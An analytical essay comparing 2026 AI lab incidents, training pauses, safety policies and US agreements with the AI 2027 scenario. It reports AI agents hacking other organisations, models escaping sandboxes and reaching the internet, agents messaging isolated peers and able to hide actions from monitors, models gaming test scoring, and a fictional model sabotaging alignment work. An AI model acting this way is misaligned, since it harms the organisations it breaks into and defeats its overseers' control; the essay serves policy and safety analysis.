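By the end of September 2026, four companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked another company after a set-up mistake in a security test gave it access to the internet. Google's Gemini got into three companies, once by guessing passwords and twice by finding them in a public repository.

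These are much clearer warnings than OpenBrain gets. Its safety team has to argue from noise and probe readings, whereas Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. But a break-in doesn't by itself show what a model's goals are. METR investigated the attack and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. A model that breaks the rules to do well on a test is closer to Agent-3, whose goal is to make its work look good, than to Agent-4, which plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

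The public sometimes found out late. Google disclosed its May incident in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. In AI 2027, the public also learns about Agent-4 from a newspaper.

### The decisions to pause

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. In all five cases below, the company itself made the decision.

| Decision | Trigger | Evidence | What stopped | How long | What rivals did |
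|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox | Strong: the model had acted outside its limits | Training of models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks, and until August 28 for the largest run | xAI and DeepSeek released models that month |
| Anthropic, August | Followed Claude's break-ins at three organisations | Strong: Anthropic's own test records | Outside hacking tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks | OpenAI paused some training too |
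| OpenAI, September | A research model got onto the internet | Strong: OpenAI caught it doing so | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI, September 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do | Moderate: internal tests and researchers' concerns | The planned October release | Open-ended | Google announced a new model two days later |
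| Anthropic, November | No incident | None needed | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | OpenAI's leaders proposed a flexible cap on superintelligence |

The August pause came first. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also moved resources to safety. A sandbox is a closed-off environment meant to contain a model while it works, so an escape is a containment failure whatever its cause.

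The September pause is the closest real parallel to what OpenBrain's safety team asks for. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and also stopped using its most capable models inside the company. It paused because of its own model's behaviour, at a time when it had the leading model on Epoch's index and a competitor was only weeks behind.

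OpenAI resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If its lead over Anthropic was four to six weeks, the 11-day pause was equal to roughly a quarter to two fifths of that lead. OpenAI probably lost less of its lead than that, because a pause in one kind of training doesn't stop all research.

OpenAI used the time to improve its defences. It told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to message agents they were supposed to be isolated from. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. As The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains, Brotli's developers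 had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version.

OpenAI patched the flaws, restricted internet access, and started again. It said it had found in tests no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting it, which did not rule out harder ways. On October 22, METR and the research group Redwood Research also reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

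In AI 2027's terms, this was the CEO's compromise plus a short pause. OpenAI made it harder for its models to escape and easier to catch them, but it did not shelve a model and go back to an older one. That is a sensible response while people can still contain their models. It would do much less against Agent-4, which runs OpenBrain's computer security.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the October vote in another way. The warning came from the company's own researchers and from tests, and no one outside the company had been harmed. OpenAI acted on the warning by giving up a product launch, whereas OpenBrain's committee has to decide whether to keep using a model inside the company. A company can cancel a release and lose revenue while still using the model to speed up its research.

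### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to at least January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment before it trained anything more capable, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

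He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. However, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security in January.

Besides the delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. The company has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and it trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the weights harder to steal. A reader's comment under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, argues that these steps also take substantial resources. OpenBrain, by comparison, has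 only ten people working on alignment and tightens its security after China has stolen Agent-2.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts what he takes to be Amodei's view, that careful management and moderate caution can make the risks of AI very small. Anthropic wants to set an example that other companies will follow, but it is also racing to superintelligence, and Zvi thinks this encourages others to race too. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate.

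Anthropic was under commercial pressure not to delay. It had listed its shares on the Nasdaq only 11 days earlier, raising $81.3 billion, and UNN reports that the price had since fallen below its initial level. That makes the delay better evidence of sincerity than a promise would be. Still, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

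Delaying a model that doesn't exist yet is also much easier than giving up one that does. Anthropic kept all the research help it gets from its current models, whereas OpenBrain's research multiplier falls from 70 to 20 when it drops Agent-4.

### What the pauses cost

None of these companies had a decisive lead. In the race ending of AI 2027, the vote comes two months before superintelligence, and whoever falls behind then may never catch up. In 2026, a company that lost the top position could expect to regain it with its next model or the one after. A pause of 11 days or six weeks cost money and hurt a company's prestige, but was unlikely to determine who would reach superintelligence first.

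The 2026 pauses show that real companies will stop for a few weeks when their models do something visibly alarming. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders do less when they first see the evidence against Agent-4 in September 2027. Nobody has yet had to act on ambiguous evidence when doing so might cause a permanent loss.

Anthropic released a new model during OpenAI's September pause, even though Amodei had called for the industry to slow down ten days earlier. Companies can want the whole industry to slow down and still be unwilling to fall behind their competitors.

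### What the companies have promised

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic thus settled in advance the same trade-off that OpenBrain's committee faces. With the leading American companies only weeks apart, the condition for a pause would rarely be met. The delay in November went further than the policy seems to require, so the policy isn't a reliable guide to what Anthropic will do.

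Amodei's position also changed during the year. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, although "progress will still seem fast". He proposed that companies accept outside evaluators on their premises, that democratic governments and industry regulate the pace together, and that the US coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He still opposes a complete stop, which he considers unworkable and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

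By November he was asking for a law, arguing that one company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone. The law would apply only to the companies with the most advanced models. They would have to assess a new model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it, and a regulator could block any of these steps. In AI 2027, such a law would have given someone outside OpenBrain the power to stop Agent-4 before there was a scandal. The proposal lets the regulator decide how capable a model has to be before the strictest rules apply.

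The part most relevant to the branch point is a waiting period: a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one during the new model's first 60 to 90 days. Agent-4 arrives in September 2027 and finishes Agent-5 in November, so such a rule would have kept it from starting on Agent-5 until November or December. The safety team would have had time to gather evidence before the most dangerous step.

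The rule would also have used up OpenBrain's whole two-month lead over DeepCent, which American law doesn't bind. Amodei would exempt safety work, so OpenBrain could have kept using Agent-4 for alignment research, the one job in which its researchers had evidence of sabotage.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for its own models. The faster research is moving, the more progress the wait delays. At twice the ordinary speed, 14 days of research produce about four weeks of ordinary progress. At the speed AI 2027 gives OpenBrain for September 2027, they produce almost a year of it. A company that accepts the rule now might be much less willing to keep it during takeoff, when it would matter most.

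A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would take effect much later than Amodei's waiting period. OpenBrain would reach it only after Agent-4 had designed Agent-5.

### What governments have agreed

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. The accord can't be enforced in court and doesn't limit how fast anyone trains a model. But a company might already have a committee when its researchers bring bad news, whereas the White House in AI 2027 has to create one in the middle of a crisis. That committee, which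 oversees OpenBrain, includes government officials with votes, while a board committee answers to the company.

The US and China had announced a regular dialogue on AI four days earlier, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. In AI 2027, China asks for arms-control talks in August 2027 without success, so the two real governments started talking at an earlier stage than the fictional ones. The incident channel could help if a model escaped and each side suspected the other of an attack. It would not let either government check whether the other had slowed down, so an American president deciding whether to pause would still have to guess what China was doing.
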